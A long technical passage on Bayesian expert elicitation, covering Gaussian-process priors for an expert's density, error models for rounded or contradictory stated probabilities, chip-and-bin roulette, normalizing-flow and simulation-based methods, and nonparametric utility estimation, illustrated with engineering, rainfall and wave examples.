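$$\mathrm{Cov}\{f(\theta),f(\varphi)\}=\sigma^2\,g(\theta)\,g(\varphi)\,c(\theta,\varphi),\qquad c(\theta,\varphi)=\exp\left\{-\frac{(\theta-\varphi)^2}{2vb}\right\},$$

where θ and φ are any two possible lifetimes. An equivalent way to write this prior is f(θ) = g(θ){1 + σz(θ)}, where z is a Gaussian process with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation c. The analyst takes a bell curve and multiplies it by a function that wanders around 1.

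The parameter σ sets how much the multiplier varies. With σ = 0.1, f usually stays within 20 per cent of the bell curve at any given point, and with σ = 0.5 it can easily be 50 per cent higher. Because the covariance contains g(θ)g(φ), f varies less where the bell curve is low. Oakley and O'Hagan chose this form because an analyst should expect less variation in f where f is small.

The parameter b sets how quickly the multiplier changes relative to the width of the bell curve. The correlation between the multiplier's values at two points one standard deviation of g apart is less than 0.01 when b = 0.1, 0.61 when b = 1 and 0.90 when b = 5. A large b therefore gives mild departures from the normal shape, such as skew, while a small b allows several separate peaks. Although the prior mean is always a normal curve, the true density can take any smooth form under this prior.

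The prior also allows f to fall below zero, which no density can do. An analyst could prevent this by putting the Gaussian process prior on log f instead, since the exponential of any real number is positive. But the expert's answers are about areas under f. The probability of failure within six years, for example, is the area up to six. If log f is normal at every point, that area is a sum of log-normal variables, which has no simple distribution, so the analyst would have to simulate whole curves to find those that match the answers. When f itself is the Gaussian process, the same step takes only matrix algebra.

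### Updating on stated probabilities

The algebra works because the expert's usual answers are linear functionals of f, meaning weighted sums of its values. A probability is the integral of f over an interval, and a mean is the integral of θf(θ). The analyst can rewrite a quantile as a probability. For example, a median of eight years means that the integral of f up to eight is 0.5. Any weighted sum of jointly normal variables is normal, so the answers and the values of f at any set of points have a joint normal distribution.

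Let D be the list of answers, H the list of values they would have if f were exactly g, and σ²A the covariance matrix of the answers. Let σ²t(θ) be the list of covariances between f(θ) and each answer. For given values of m, v, b and σ², the posterior is again a Gaussian process, with

$$E\{f(\theta)\mid D\}=g(\theta)+t(\theta)^{T}A^{-1}(D-H),$$

$$\mathrm{Cov}\{f(\theta),f(\varphi)\mid D\}=\sigma^2\left\{g(\theta)g(\varphi)c(\theta,\varphi)-t(\theta)^{T}A^{-1}t(\varphi)\right\}.$$

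These formulas generalize the ones for the patient's two pain levels. The first moves the estimate away from the bell curve in proportion to D − H, the gap between the engineer's answers and the bell curve's probabilities.

The analyst also includes in D the fact that the total area under f equals 1, which the engineer never has to state. Without this constraint, the prior allows a wide range of areas. When σ = 0.5 and b = 1, the area has a standard deviation of 0.38. Fixing the area at 1 reduces the standard deviation of f at the centre of the bell curve from 50 to 18 per cent of the curve's height, but two standard deviations from the centre it is still 47 per cent of the height there. Most of the area is near the centre, so the constraint does little to reduce uncertainty about the tails.

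Now suppose that, for a rubber seal, the analyst's g is centred on eight years with a standard deviation of three, again with b = 1. The engineer gives a probability of 0.6 that the seal fails within eight years, where the bell curve would give 0.5. The posterior mean moves the extra 0.1 of probability smoothly from later years to earlier ones, so that the density is 30 per cent above the bell curve at five years, 30 per cent below it at eleven, and only 7 per cent below it at seventeen. The parameter σ cancels out of the first formula, so it does not affect this estimate, but it scales the uncertainty. With σ = 0.5, the standard deviation of f is 11 per cent of the bell curve's height at five years and 40 per cent at two years, because a single question about the middle of the range gives little information about very early failures.

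In this calculation the engineer's 0.6 is exact, so every posterior curve has 60 per cent of its area below eight years. If she had also given 0.55 for the same event, no function could satisfy both answers and the matrix A would have no inverse. Oakley and O'Hagan allow for inexact answers by adding an error term to each stated probability.

### Sampling the curves

The analyst doesn't know m, v, b or σ² in advance. In the seal example, a bell curve centred on seven years might have served better than one centred on eight. Each of these hyperparameters (parameters of a prior) therefore has its own prior. Oakley and O'Hagan choose priors that barely constrain m, v and σ². They give log b a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, which puts b between about 0.14 and 7 with 95 per cent probability.

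Daneshkhah, Hosseinian-Far and colleagues, in *Prior elicitation and evaluation of imprecise judgements for Bayesian analysis*, set out the steps that follow. The variance σ² drops out by exact integration, leaving

$$p(m,v,b\mid D)\propto v^{-1}\,|A|^{-1/2}\,(\hat\sigma^2)^{-n/2}\,p(b),\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac{(D-H)^{T}A^{-1}(D-H)}{n-2},$$

where n is the number of items in D. The quantity σ̂² is small when a bell curve with mean m and variance v nearly reproduces the answers, so the posterior favours such curves. No formula gives the remaining integrals. The analyst uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard simulation method, to draw many sets of values for m, v and b. For each set, the computer draws one function f at a grid of points, then discards every function that is negative anywhere on the grid. The functions that survive provide the estimate of the density and the bounds around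 it. They also provide a distribution for anything the analyst can calculate from a density, such as its mean or the chance of failure within a year.

Discarding functions can waste a lot of computing. Before any data arrive, f is negative at a given point with probability 0.02 when σ = 0.5 and 0.16 when σ = 1, and the method discards a function if it is negative at even one point of the grid. Colman names the low acceptance rate as a practical obstacle to using the method for extreme rainfall. The other obstacle was the choice of g, because a gamma density suits rainfall better than a normal one but leaves the integrals in A without a closed form. Rejection also affects the results, because settings with a large σ produce more negative functions and so lose more of their draws. The surviving curves lie closer to the bell curve than the formulas alone would imply.

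### A two-peaked density and an uncertain mean

The method can represent beliefs that no normal or gamma density can. Suppose the engineer thinks that a badly fitted valve fails early and a well-fitted one lasts until it wears out. She gives a probability of 0.4 to failure between one and three years, 0.1 to failure between three and seven, and 0.4 to failure between seven and nine. The density then averages 0.2 per year in the first and last intervals and 0.025 in the middle one, so every curve that matches her answers has at least two peaks. The prior mean has only one peak, so the second peak comes from her answers.

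The number of further peaks depends on the prior for b. Daneshkhah and colleagues mention a wider prior, in which log b has variance 4 instead of 1. This lets b fall to about 0.02, where the multiplier has about two peaks per standard deviation of g. The engineer's answers cannot rule out such ripples, because a small bump with a dip beside it leaves the area over an interval unchanged. An analyst who cares about the number of peaks should ask the expert about it.

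The shape of the density also matters when the analyst wants a single number from it, such as the mean. Suppose the engineer gives a median lifetime of 8 years for a gasket, with quartiles of 4 and 16. A log-normal distribution fits these answers exactly and has a mean of 13.6 years. A log-logistic distribution, which has a similar shape but a heavier upper tail, also fits them exactly and has a mean of 17.3 years.

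A quarter of the probability lies above the upper quartile, but the quartiles don't show how far it extends, and the mean depends heavily on that distance. An analyst who fitted only the log-normal would report a mean of 13.6 years and wouldn't see that the answers were also compatible with a mean of 17.3. With the Gaussian process, each remaining curve has its own mean, and the spread of these means gives the analyst an interval instead of a single figure.

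The interval still depends on assumptions. Moving 1 per cent of the probability from just above the upper quartile out to 1,000 years would add almost 10 years to the mean without changing any quartile, so the answers alone put no upper limit on the mean. The upper end of the interval comes from the prior rather than from the expert. The prior makes such a distant lump of probability extremely unlikely, which may be a sensible judgement about most experts.

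### Heavier tails

A normal g does most harm in the tails. Suppose an expert gives a median of 0 for the error of a clock, in seconds, with quartiles of −2 and 2. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.97 fits these answers exactly, and so does a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails. The chance of an error greater than twelve seconds in either direction is about 1 in 19,000 under the normal and about 1 in 10 under the Cauchy. Gosling (2008) shows in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* that an analyst can fit a Cauchy distribution to an expert whose beliefs follow a normal one, and recommends telling experts what the fitted distribution implies about their beliefs.

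A Gaussian process built on a normal g has the same problem. At twelve seconds the bell curve is almost zero, and the uncertainty about f is proportional to it, so the analyst appears to know that large errors are nearly impossible. In the clock example the problem is worse. A normal curve reproduces the answers exactly, so D − H can be zero, which makes σ̂² zero too. The posterior for m and v then concentrates on that one curve, leaving no uncertainty about the expert's density. This can happen whenever an expert gives three symmetrical quartiles, which is a natural answer.

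Gosling, O'Hagan and Oakley (2007), in *Nonparametric elicitation for heavy-tailed prior distributions*, identified both problems and replaced the normal density with a t density. The t density has an extra parameter, the degrees of freedom, which governs the weight of the tails. They gave this parameter a uniform prior from 0 to 40, which covers tails from heavier than the Cauchy's to close to the normal's. They also replaced the vague prior for σ² with a joint prior for σ² and b that avoids values at which every draw would stay very close to the t density. This prior favours settings where fewer than a fifth of the draws have three or more peaks and no more than a tenth of the points are negative. These limits are the analyst's judgements about what experts' densities usually look like.

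The same paper adds new kinds of question. The slope of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process, so if the expert names the most likely value, the analyst can add a slope of zero there to D. The analyst also specifies that the curve bends downwards there, because a slope of zero could equally mark the bottom of a dip. Specifying that f is positive at a chosen set of points helps with the rejection problem, because the analyst then produces fewer negative functions and saves a good deal of computing time.

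### Several quantities at once

An expert's opinions about two quantities are often connected. If the engineer gives each of two bearings in the same pump a 0.3 chance of failing within six years, the chance that both fail would be 0.09 if the failures were independent. She might say 0.2, because dirty oil would damage both. Moala and O'Hagan (2010) extend the Gaussian process to a density over several quantities. The expert gives the mean, mode or quantiles of each quantity separately, and a few joint probabilities such as the 0.2. A joint probability is the volume under f over a region, so it is a linear functional of f and the formulas keep their form. The expert does not have to state correlations, which people find hard to judge.

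However, the number of joint questions grows quickly with the number of quantities. Ten quantities form 45 pairs, and asking one question about each pair still doesn't show how three quantities behave together. Later researchers have looked for other kinds of answers. *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (2020) follows Oakley and O'Hagan in treating elicitation as statistical inference, but asks the expert for probabilities of observable data instead of a model's parameters. It returns to a parametric family for the prior. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) also uses a parametric family, but asks the expert for example values and how plausible each one is, then fits the density at those points. The argument is that examples are still natural to give when there are many quantities, while summaries such as quantiles become harder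 to explain.

Other recent work keeps the flexible density but replaces the Gaussian process with a normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one through a series of reversible steps. A flow always gives a valid density, so the analyst never has to reject one. Bockting, Radev and Bürkner (2024), in *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows*, simulate data from the current prior, calculate the same summaries that the expert gave, and adjust the network to bring the simulated summaries closer to the expert's. They note that this method needs more information from the expert than a parametric prior does, particularly about how the quantities depend on one another.

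The method of Bockting and colleagues is more flexible but treats uncertainty differently, with no response model and no posterior over densities. They run the training several times, obtain several priors that match the expert about equally well, and either choose one with the expert's help or average them. In the average, a run whose total discrepancy exceeds the best run's by Δ gets a weight proportional to exp(−Δ). The variation between runs shows that the expert's answers do not fully determine the prior, but it reflects the behaviour of the training procedure and cannot be read directly as a probability.

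*Preferential Normalizing Flows* (2024) learns a density from an expert's rankings of possible values, which are easier to give than numbers. The researchers found that a flexible flow easily collapses or puts probability in the wrong places. They fixed this with a prior over the functions the network can produce, and ten rankings were then enough to recover the correct density in one of their examples. The network needs this assumption about plausible shapes for the same reason that Oakley and O'Hagan needed a prior for b.

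### Draws that are always densities

Colman keeps the Gaussian process but removes the need for rejection. The analyst chooses a set of points called knots and builds the density as a weighted sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each knot. Each bump has height 1 at its own knot and 0 at every other knot, so its weight equals the density at its knot. Between neighbouring knots the density only rises or only falls, so it is non-negative everywhere if no weight is negative, and it has a single peak if the weights rise to one knot and fall after it. The stated quantiles and the total area of 1 become linear equations in the weights.

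A Gaussian process gives the weights a joint normal prior, and the computer samples only from the region where all the equations and inequalities hold. Every draw is then a valid density that matches the expert's answers. Before sampling, a linear program searches for one set of weights that satisfies the conditions. If it finds none, the analyst knows that no density of the chosen form fits, without having to simulate thousands of curves.

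The drawback is that the computation is slower and somewhat fragile. Colman used 14 knots for two of the rainfall quantities and 32 for the third, and found that some combinations of knots and kernel settings made the computation fail. Using more knots allows for more possible densities but takes longer, which matters when the expert is present. *Conditioning Gaussian Processes on Almost Anything* (2026) presents a more general tool that may help. In one example, it drew functions that had to pass through seven observations, never decrease and stay within fixed bounds. It matched the quality of a method designed for those constraints without taking much longer. The example did not involve elicitation, but a cumulative distribution function has to satisfy the same kinds of constraint.

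For a live session, Colman used a simpler density made of straight lines. The expert was Rod Rainey, an offshore engineer, and one quantity he assessed was the ten-year wave at a buoy in the Gulf of Alaska, the wave height with a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded in any year. Rainey gave a minimum of 13 metres, a maximum of 19, tertiles of 15 and 17, and a most likely value of 16. Tertiles divide the probability into thirds, so his answers put one third in each two-metre stretch. But a density that peaks at 16 must have its middle third in a narrower stretch than the outer two. A straight-line density fitted to these numbers would fall to zero at 16, where Rainey wanted its peak. He worked out the contradiction himself and moved the tertiles to 15.5 and 16.5, which gives a density of 0.40 at 16 metres and 0.27 at each tertile.

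The tertiles were coherent as probabilities and conflicted only with the judgement that the density peaks at 16, so an analyst who had not asked about the peak would have fitted them without difficulty. Rainey blamed the slip on his unfamiliarity with tertiles, and from then on insisted on discussing the most likely value before giving his tertiles.

Rainey had also answered questions about the same wave some 20 months earlier. He had kept no record of that session and did not look back at it. His earlier answers were a minimum of 13 metres, tertiles of 17 and 21, and a maximum of 25. In 2022 he thus put a probability of one third on heights above 21 metres, but in 2024 he ruled out anything above 19. A Gaussian process fitted to either session would have produced curves that all matched that session's answers exactly, but none that matched the answers from the other session. The posterior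 spread reflects the range of densities that fit one set of answers. It does not include the chance that the expert would answer differently on another day, unless the analyst adds that chance to the response model.

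## Allowing for rounding, vagueness and contradiction in stated probabilities

A Gaussian process that treats an expert's answers as exact cannot use two different answers about the same event, because the matrix A then has no inverse. Suppose the engineer says early in the interview that a hose has a 0.25 probability of failing within two years, and later says 0.35. The analyst could drop one answer or average the two by hand, but the result would not show how much the contradiction should reduce confidence in it.

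### An error term for each answer

Oakley and O'Hagan, and later Daneshkhah and colleagues, write each stated probability as p* = p + ε, where p is the true area under the expert's density and ε is a normal error with mean 0 and variance τ². In the matrix formulas, the analyst adds τ² to the diagonal entry for each stated probability, but not to the entry for the total area, because that area is exactly 1. The matrix then has an inverse even when it includes both answers about the hose.

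Upper and lower probabilities are another way to express vagueness, but Daneshkhah and colleagues point out that the expert would then have to state two numbers exactly instead of one. A normal error has no sharp limits, and it makes values near the stated one more probable than values further away.

Suppose that before the interview the analyst's distribution for p, the probability that the hose fails within two years, is normal with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. Let the errors be independent with standard deviation 0.05. The prior has precision 1/0.1² = 100 and each answer has precision 1/0.05² = 400, so

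$$\text{mean}=\frac{100(0.2)+400(0.25)+400(0.35)}{900}=0.289,\qquad \text{s.d.}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{900}}=0.033.$$

If the wording of the question made her overstate both answers by 0.1, she would have said 0.15 and 0.25 with neutral wording, and the posterior mean would have been 0.2. The shared error raises the posterior mean by 0.089, nearly three times the posterior standard deviation, which is still 0.033. The gap between the two answers is also still 0.1, so the analyst cannot detect the error from their disagreement. If the analyst adds a shared error term, like the bias b in the patient's utilities, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the posterior standard deviation rises to 0.052.

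In the seal example, the estimate did not depend on σ, the parameter for how far the density may stray from the bell curve. Once the model allows for errors in the answers, the estimate depends on σ relative to τ. An analyst who expects larger departures from the bell curve will attribute more of a surprising answer to the expert's belief and less to error.

### How large an error to assume

The size of the error can differ between answers, and Daneshkhah and colleagues suggest choosing it in consultation with the expert. For example, the error in each stated probability p* could have a standard deviation of 0.1p*(1 − p*), which is 0.025 when p* is 0.5 and 0.016 when p* is 0.2.

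Even errors this small can make awkward answers compatible with a simple density. Suppose an expert divides an engine's possible lifetimes into six intervals of equal width and gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.25, 0.24, 0.26, 0.10 and 0.05. The third probability is slightly lower than its neighbours, so any density that fits exactly must have two peaks. But the dip is only 0.01, and the assumed errors in the three middle answers have standard deviations of about 0.019, so the analyst can attribute the dip to error. The same rule would not remove the second peak from the engineer's density for the valve, because she gave 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 to early, middle and late failure, and errors of 0.009 to 0.024 are far too small to explain so large a dip.

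Small errors in an expert's answers matter more in the tails of the distribution. Gosling considers an expert who gives the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of a standard normal distribution. If the answers are exact, they rule out a Cauchy distribution, because one with the right quartiles has its 10th percentile at −2.08 instead of −1.28. But if each probability can be off by up to 0.025 and each value by up to 0.05, a Cauchy distribution with a scale of about 0.55 fits all five answers, so the expert's distribution could have much heavier tails than the normal. Feedback on the fitted distribution may help, but Gosling notes that it cannot make the expert's judgements exact.

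One weakness of the engine rule is that p*(1 − p*) approaches zero at the extremes. The rule would give an answer of 0.001 an error of only 0.0001, although few people can distinguish one chance in a thousand from one in five hundred. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* examines a similar rule for experts who rate the plausibility of example values. If the error is proportional to the density, the analyst learns most by asking about values the expert considers almost impossible. For a normal belief with an unknown centre, questions four standard deviations from the centre gave one-sixteenth the squared error of questions one standard deviation away.

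Adding a small constant error to every rating reverses this result. The best questions then lie 1.1 to 1.6 standard deviations from the centre, depending on the size of the constant, and questions at four standard deviations are roughly a thousand times worse than the best. An analyst who uses the engine rule for stated probabilities could add a constant in the same way.

The same paper tests whether people's errors look like noise, using eleven data sets in which people estimated the annual number of deaths from various causes. If the analyst treats every deviation from the truth as noise, the typical error is between 2.9 and 13.3 times the quantity being estimated. Most of this is compression, meaning that people overstate rare causes relative to common ones. In the median data set, the judged number of deaths rose as the true number to the power 0.48, so a cause that kills a hundred times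 as many people seemed only about nine times as deadly. When the response model includes compression, the typical error falls to between 0.79 and 1.97 times the quantity.

These people were recalling facts about the world, which may be harder than comparing values within one's own belief. But if an expert compressed her ratings of a normal density to the power 0.48, the fitted curve would have the right centre but be 1.44 times too wide, and more ratings would not narrow it. In simulations with compression of about this strength, the estimated centre of a normal distribution was almost unbiased, but the estimated shape of a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, was wrong even with unlimited ratings. Assuming that errors average zero would have hidden this bias by treating it as noise.

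### Chips and bins

In the roulette method, the analyst divides the range of the unknown quantity into bins and gives the expert a fixed number of chips to place in them. If she puts three of ten chips in a bin, that counts as a stated probability of 0.3. She sees her opinion as a histogram and never has to name a probability. But with ten chips she can express probabilities only in tenths, so each may be wrong by up to 0.05. For an event with a probability of 0.053, she must choose between 0 and 0.1.

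Daneshkhah and colleagues model this rounding with errors between −a and a, where a is half the value of a chip. The errors must sum to zero, because both the true and the stated probabilities sum to 1. Each step of the simulation draws a set of errors, uses them to correct the stated probabilities, and applies the formulas for exact answers to the corrected values. The spread of the final curves therefore includes the effect of rounding.

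To produce errors that sum to zero, they draw independent uniform numbers, subtract the average, and scale the results down so that none exceeds a. With four bins, the errors then have a standard deviation of 0.33a. Uniform errors that satisfy the same condition without any scaling have a standard deviation of 0.55a. The procedure therefore understates the size of rounding errors by about 40 per cent.

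They tested the model on an imaginary expert whose belief about a component's chance of success follows a Beta(4, 2) distribution. The four bins were below 0.4, 0.4 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.8, and above 0.8. The method gave these estimates of the mean of the expert's distribution:

| Chips | Estimated mean | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.714 | 0.694 to 0.734 | 0.040 |
| 20 | 0.695 | 0.684 to 0.706 | 0.023 |
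| 40 | 0.711 | 0.705 to 0.717 | 0.013 |

More chips narrow the interval, as they should. But the mean of a Beta(4, 2) distribution is 4/6 = 0.667, which lies below all three intervals. The estimate is almost five standard deviations too high with 10 or 20 chips, and about fourteen too high with 40. The true variance, 0.032, lies within the variance intervals for 10 and 20 chips but above the one for 40.

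Rounding cannot explain the error in the mean. With 40 chips, it moves about 0.012 of the probability from the lowest bin to the highest, which raises the mean by only about 0.01, while the estimate is too high by 0.044. Correcting the size of the rounding errors would widen the intervals by a factor of about 1.6, and all three would still exclude 0.667. Placing each bin's probability at the bin's midpoint is a much cruder calculation, but it gives a more accurate mean, 0.67 with 10 chips and 0.65 with 20.

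Part of the error may come from the outer bins. The prior for the expert's density starts from a normal curve, which extends above 1, although a chance of success cannot. A normal curve fitted to the 40-chip answers has a mean of about 0.685 and puts 5 per cent of its probability above 1. That would account for less than half of the error, and the rest is unexplained. The error is present at every number of chips, so the interval narrows towards the wrong value. An analyst with a real expert would not know the true mean and would probably take the narrowing as a sign of success.

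Real people bring a further bias to the task, because the number of bins affects the probabilities they give. Rakow, O'Hagan and Buck (2006), in *Trial Roulette*, collected more than 700 distributions from 121 participants. In 77 per cent of 52 comparisons between groups, participants gave a region more probability when two or three bins covered it than when one did, and they gave it less in only 4 per cent. Using 33 chips instead of 20 made no systematic difference. When people assessed the same quantity twice, their two histograms agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.94.

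A rounding model does not capture this effect, because its errors average zero however the analyst draws the bins. Repeated histograms agree closely, so an analyst who estimated the error from repetitions would conclude that it was small, even though using the same bins reproduces the bias each time.

### Errors that change smoothly from one value to the next

If errors are independent, an expert who answers enough questions will also reveal her density almost exactly. She might even draw the whole curve on a screen. Daneshkhah and colleagues think it unreasonable for the analyst to have no uncertainty left at that point, since the expert might have found a slightly different curve just as good. They also expect errors at neighbouring values to be similar. If the engineer overstates the density at five years, she probably overstates it at five and a half.

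Their second model therefore replaces the separate errors with a smooth distortion q(θ):

$$f^*(\theta)=f(\theta)+q(\theta).$$

Here f is the expert's true density and f* is the density she reports. The distortion has its own Gaussian process prior with mean zero, and its total area is zero, so f* still has an area of 1. Its covariance is σ₂²g(θ)g(φ)c₂(θ, φ), where g is the bell curve and c₂ is a correlation with its own smoothness parameter. The covariance of f has the same form, with σ₁ and c₁ in place of σ₂ and c₂.

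Suppose the expert draws the whole of f*, and the two correlations are the same. Leaving aside the conditions on total area, the analyst's standard deviation for f at any point is then

$$g(\theta)\,\frac{\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}.$$

With σ₁ = 0.5 and σ₂ = 0.1, this is 9.8 per cent of the bell curve's height, and asking more questions about the same curve cannot reduce it. The conditions on area reduce it near the centre but hardly change it in the tails.

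The formula that Daneshkhah and colleagues give for the posterior is for f*, the reported density. An analyst who wants the true density needs

$$E\{f(\theta)\mid D\}=g(\theta)+\sigma_1^2\,t_1(\theta)^{T}\left(\sigma_1^2A_1+\sigma_2^2A_2\right)^{-1}(D-H),$$

where σ₁²A₁ and σ₂²A₂ are the parts of the answers' covariance matrix that come from f and q, and σ₁²t₁(θ) lists the covariances between f(θ) and the answers. The difference matters because the estimate of f* reproduces the answers, distortion included.

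The answers inform the analyst only about the sum of f and q, so only the priors can separate the two, and in this model they barely do. The departure of f from the bell curve and the distortion q both have mean zero, zero total area and the same form of covariance, and their parameters have the same priors. An analyst could exchange the two without changing the probability of any set of answers. By symmetry, the best estimate of f lies exactly halfway between the bell curve and the best estimate of f*. If the engineer reports a second peak, the model attributes half of it to her belief and half to distortion, however carefully she drew it. Only the rule that f cannot be negative breaks the symmetry, and it has no effect where the density is well above zero.

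The analyst must therefore supply the missing information through the priors. With σ₁ = 0.5 and σ₂ = 0.1, for example, the model assigns 96 per cent of any departure from the bell curve to f. These values reflect the analyst's opinion that experts report their densities quite faithfully, which the analyst cannot test using the answers.

If the distortion changes between interviews but the belief does not, a second interview can help, because the difference between the two reported curves shows how large q tends to be. Rainey's two sessions on the Alaskan wave suggest that it can be large, unless he had changed his mind between them. A distortion that recurs in every interview would still count as part of f. To separate such a distortion from the belief, the analyst needs outside evidence, such as the expert's answers to questions whose true answers are known.

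### Probabilities of observable data

Some of the vagueness may come from asking experts about unfamiliar quantities. An expert on children's growth knows how tall ten-year-olds are, but may have no opinion about the rate parameters in a growth equation. *elicito* (2025), which presents a software package for building priors from expert judgement, calls questions about parameters "structural" and questions about outcomes "predictive".

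*Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* combines predictive questions with a response model for noisy answers. The analyst divides the possible outcomes into n ranges, and the expert gives a probability for each. Any candidate prior for the parameters also implies probabilities P₁, …, Pₙ for these ranges. The response model says that the stated probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for sets of positive numbers that sum to 1. Its means are the Pᵢ, and each answer has variance

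$$\frac{P_i(1-P_i)}{\alpha+1}.$$

A large α means the stated probabilities are close to the implied ones. The computer searches for the prior and the α that make the expert's answers most probable.

Unlike normal errors, Dirichlet errors can never produce a negative probability or a total other than 1. They also allow much more error in the probabilities of rare events than the engine rule does. If α = 14 and the implied probability is 0.01, the answer has a standard deviation of 0.026, compared with 0.001 under the engine rule. But the method returns a single best prior rather than a distribution over the priors that might have produced the answers, so the noise affects the estimate but the method provides no interval around it.

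The parameter α measures how well the fitted prior reproduces the answers, not how accurate they are. Five doctoral students in computer science each described the heights of boys and men at four ages, and also answered direct questions about the parameters of a growth model. One student's answers about heights gave a mean adult height of 174.5 cm, with α = 6.9. A published fit to real data gave almost the same mean, 174.6 cm. Another student's answers about heights had a higher α of 14.0 but gave a mean of 191.7 cm. That student's direct answers about the parameters gave 172.7 cm, much closer to the published figure, with an α of only 1.3.

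A low α is also ambiguous, because the expert may have answered carelessly or the chosen family may contain no prior that matches a careful answer. In the height study, the students were given fixed probabilities, such as 0.10 and 0.25, and named the heights that cut them off. Any error was therefore in the heights, but the response model put it in the probabilities.

### Verdicts on simulated data

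Thomas, Pesonen and Corander (2020), in *Probabilistic Elicitation of Expert Knowledge Through Assessment of Computer Simulations*, do without numerical answers. The computer picks a value of the parameter θ, simulates data from it, and asks the expert whether the data look realistic. The response model is

$$P(\text{realistic}\mid\theta)=\Phi\{h(\theta)\},$$

where h has a Gaussian process prior and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any real number into a probability. This is a Gaussian process classifier. After the verdicts, the analyst multiplies the estimated probability of "realistic" at each θ by a prior for θ, rescales the product so that its area is 1, and takes the result as the expert's belief.

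Contradictory answers cause no difficulty here. If the expert accepts one simulation and rejects another from the same θ, the estimated probability at that θ moves towards one half. Some contradiction is natural, because two simulations from the same θ can look quite different.

It is harder to say what the resulting distribution means. Thomas and colleagues tested the method on an automated expert that is certain a coin is fair. It sees simulations of 100 tosses and accepts any with between 35 and 65 heads. The distribution for its belief should be a single spike at one half. But the expert also accepts about 87 per cent of simulations from a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads. With a uniform prior and an unlimited number of verdicts, the method would give a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the expert accepted only 45 to 55 heads, the standard deviation would be 0.058, although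 the belief is the same. In this case, the width reflects only the expert's tolerance and the randomness of the simulations.

Tolerance also affects a diagnostic that Thomas and colleagues propose, the overall probability that a simulation looks realistic. They interpret a low value as a sign that the statistical model is wrong. For the automated expert, the model of coin tossing is exactly right, but this probability is 0.31 under the wide rule and 0.11 under the narrow one.

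The same difficulty appeared when five Norwegians judged simulated samples of 100 voters, in which one parameter between 0 and 1 controlled how widely the voters scattered across political parties. Some participants rejected nearly everything, and their distributions came out almost flat. In a second version, participants chose the more realistic of two simulations, so they didn't need a standard of acceptance. All the distributions from this version were informative. Their averages had means of 0.29 for the United States and 0.42 for Norway, which has more parties. The means from the single verdicts were 0.40 and 0.46.

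Comparing pairs doesn't protect against a mistaken idea of what random data look like. An expert who believes that a fair coin almost always gives close to 50 heads in 100 tosses will reject many ordinary samples. If she accepted only samples with 45 to 55 heads, she would reject 27 per cent of the simulations from a fair coin. When comparing two samples, she would favour the one closer to 50 heads each time, even if both came from the same coin. Her verdicts would follow a smooth, repeatable pattern, which the classifier would learn as part of her belief about the coin.

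## Modelling a utility function from noisy answers

A utility function suits a Gaussian process better than a density does, because it can be negative and has no fixed area, so the analyst does not have to discard any draws. The difficulty is that standard gambles, which produce a number for each option, are hard to answer, and people often contradict themselves. Choosing between two options is easier but shows only which one the respondent prefers.

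### Numerical answers from standard gambles

Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian (2018), in *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions*, start with a list of options and the utility that the respondent's answers imply for each. They call the answers noise-free if all of them are consistent with one underlying utility function, and noisy otherwise. If the answers are noise-free, the estimated curve should pass exactly through them, and the analyst is uncertain only about options the respondent has not valued. Noise makes the analyst uncertain about the valued options too.

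Their model is u(x) = θh(x) + z(x). The trend h is a simple curve that the analyst chooses, such as √x, and θ is its unknown weight. The departure z is a Gaussian process with mean zero and a Matérn kernel, which produces functions smooth enough to have a slope and a curvature at every point. The estimate for a new option x is

$$\hat u(x)=\hat\theta\,h(x)+c(x)^{T}C^{-1}(\mathbf{u}-\hat\theta\,\mathbf{h}),$$

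where **u** lists the respondent's answers and **h** the trend's values for the same options. The matrix C contains the correlations of z between those options, and c(x) contains their correlations with x. If x is an option the respondent has valued, the formula returns the stated value. For noisy answers, Gu and colleagues add an independent error to each one, and the curve can then miss them. They also estimate the variance of z from the answers instead of fixing it in advance, so answers that stray far from the trend give wide intervals.

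Analysts more often fit a standard curve or join the answers with straight lines. A standard curve, such as an exponential function, fits the answers poorly when the respondent's utility has another shape. Straight lines pass through every answer, and Gu and colleagues prove that they are also the posterior mean of a Gaussian process, the Wiener process, whose kernel is k(s, t) = min(s, t). However, each estimate between two answers depends only on those two, whereas a smoother kernel uses all the answers. With straight lines, if the patient's utility is 0.9 at pain level 2 and 0.5 at level 6, with no answers in between, the estimate for level 4 is 0.7 whatever the patient said about the other levels.

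The table gives mean squared errors, in millionths, from some of the simulations. In these, the true curve was x^0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Gaussian process had √x as its trend.

| Answers | Gaussian process | Straight lines | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 4 exact answers | 1.5 | 23 | 200 |
| Simulated, 7 exact answers | 0.28 | 5.0 | 200 |
| Simulated, 10 noisy answers | 9.1 | 17 | 200 |
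| Real, losses of money | 890 | 970 | 1,700 |
| Real, gains of money | 74 | 82 | 110 |

More answers do not improve the fit of the exponential curve, because its shape is wrong. With four exact answers, the Gaussian process has about a fifteenth of the error of straight lines. With noisy answers, its error is about half that of straight lines, even though the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.005. A list of probabilities in steps of 10 per cent, like the one Robinson and colleagues used, causes larger errors from rounding, about 0.03. Straight lines had the smaller error in a few simulations where the true curve was a strongly bent exponential.

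The real answers came from 48 people who compared gambles. Gu and colleagues repeatedly hid some of each person's answers and predicted them from the rest. Predictions from the Gaussian process had 8 per cent less error than those from straight lines for losses, and 10 per cent less for gains. The hidden answers also contain errors, so even the true utility function would not predict them perfectly, and this makes the methods look more alike than they are.

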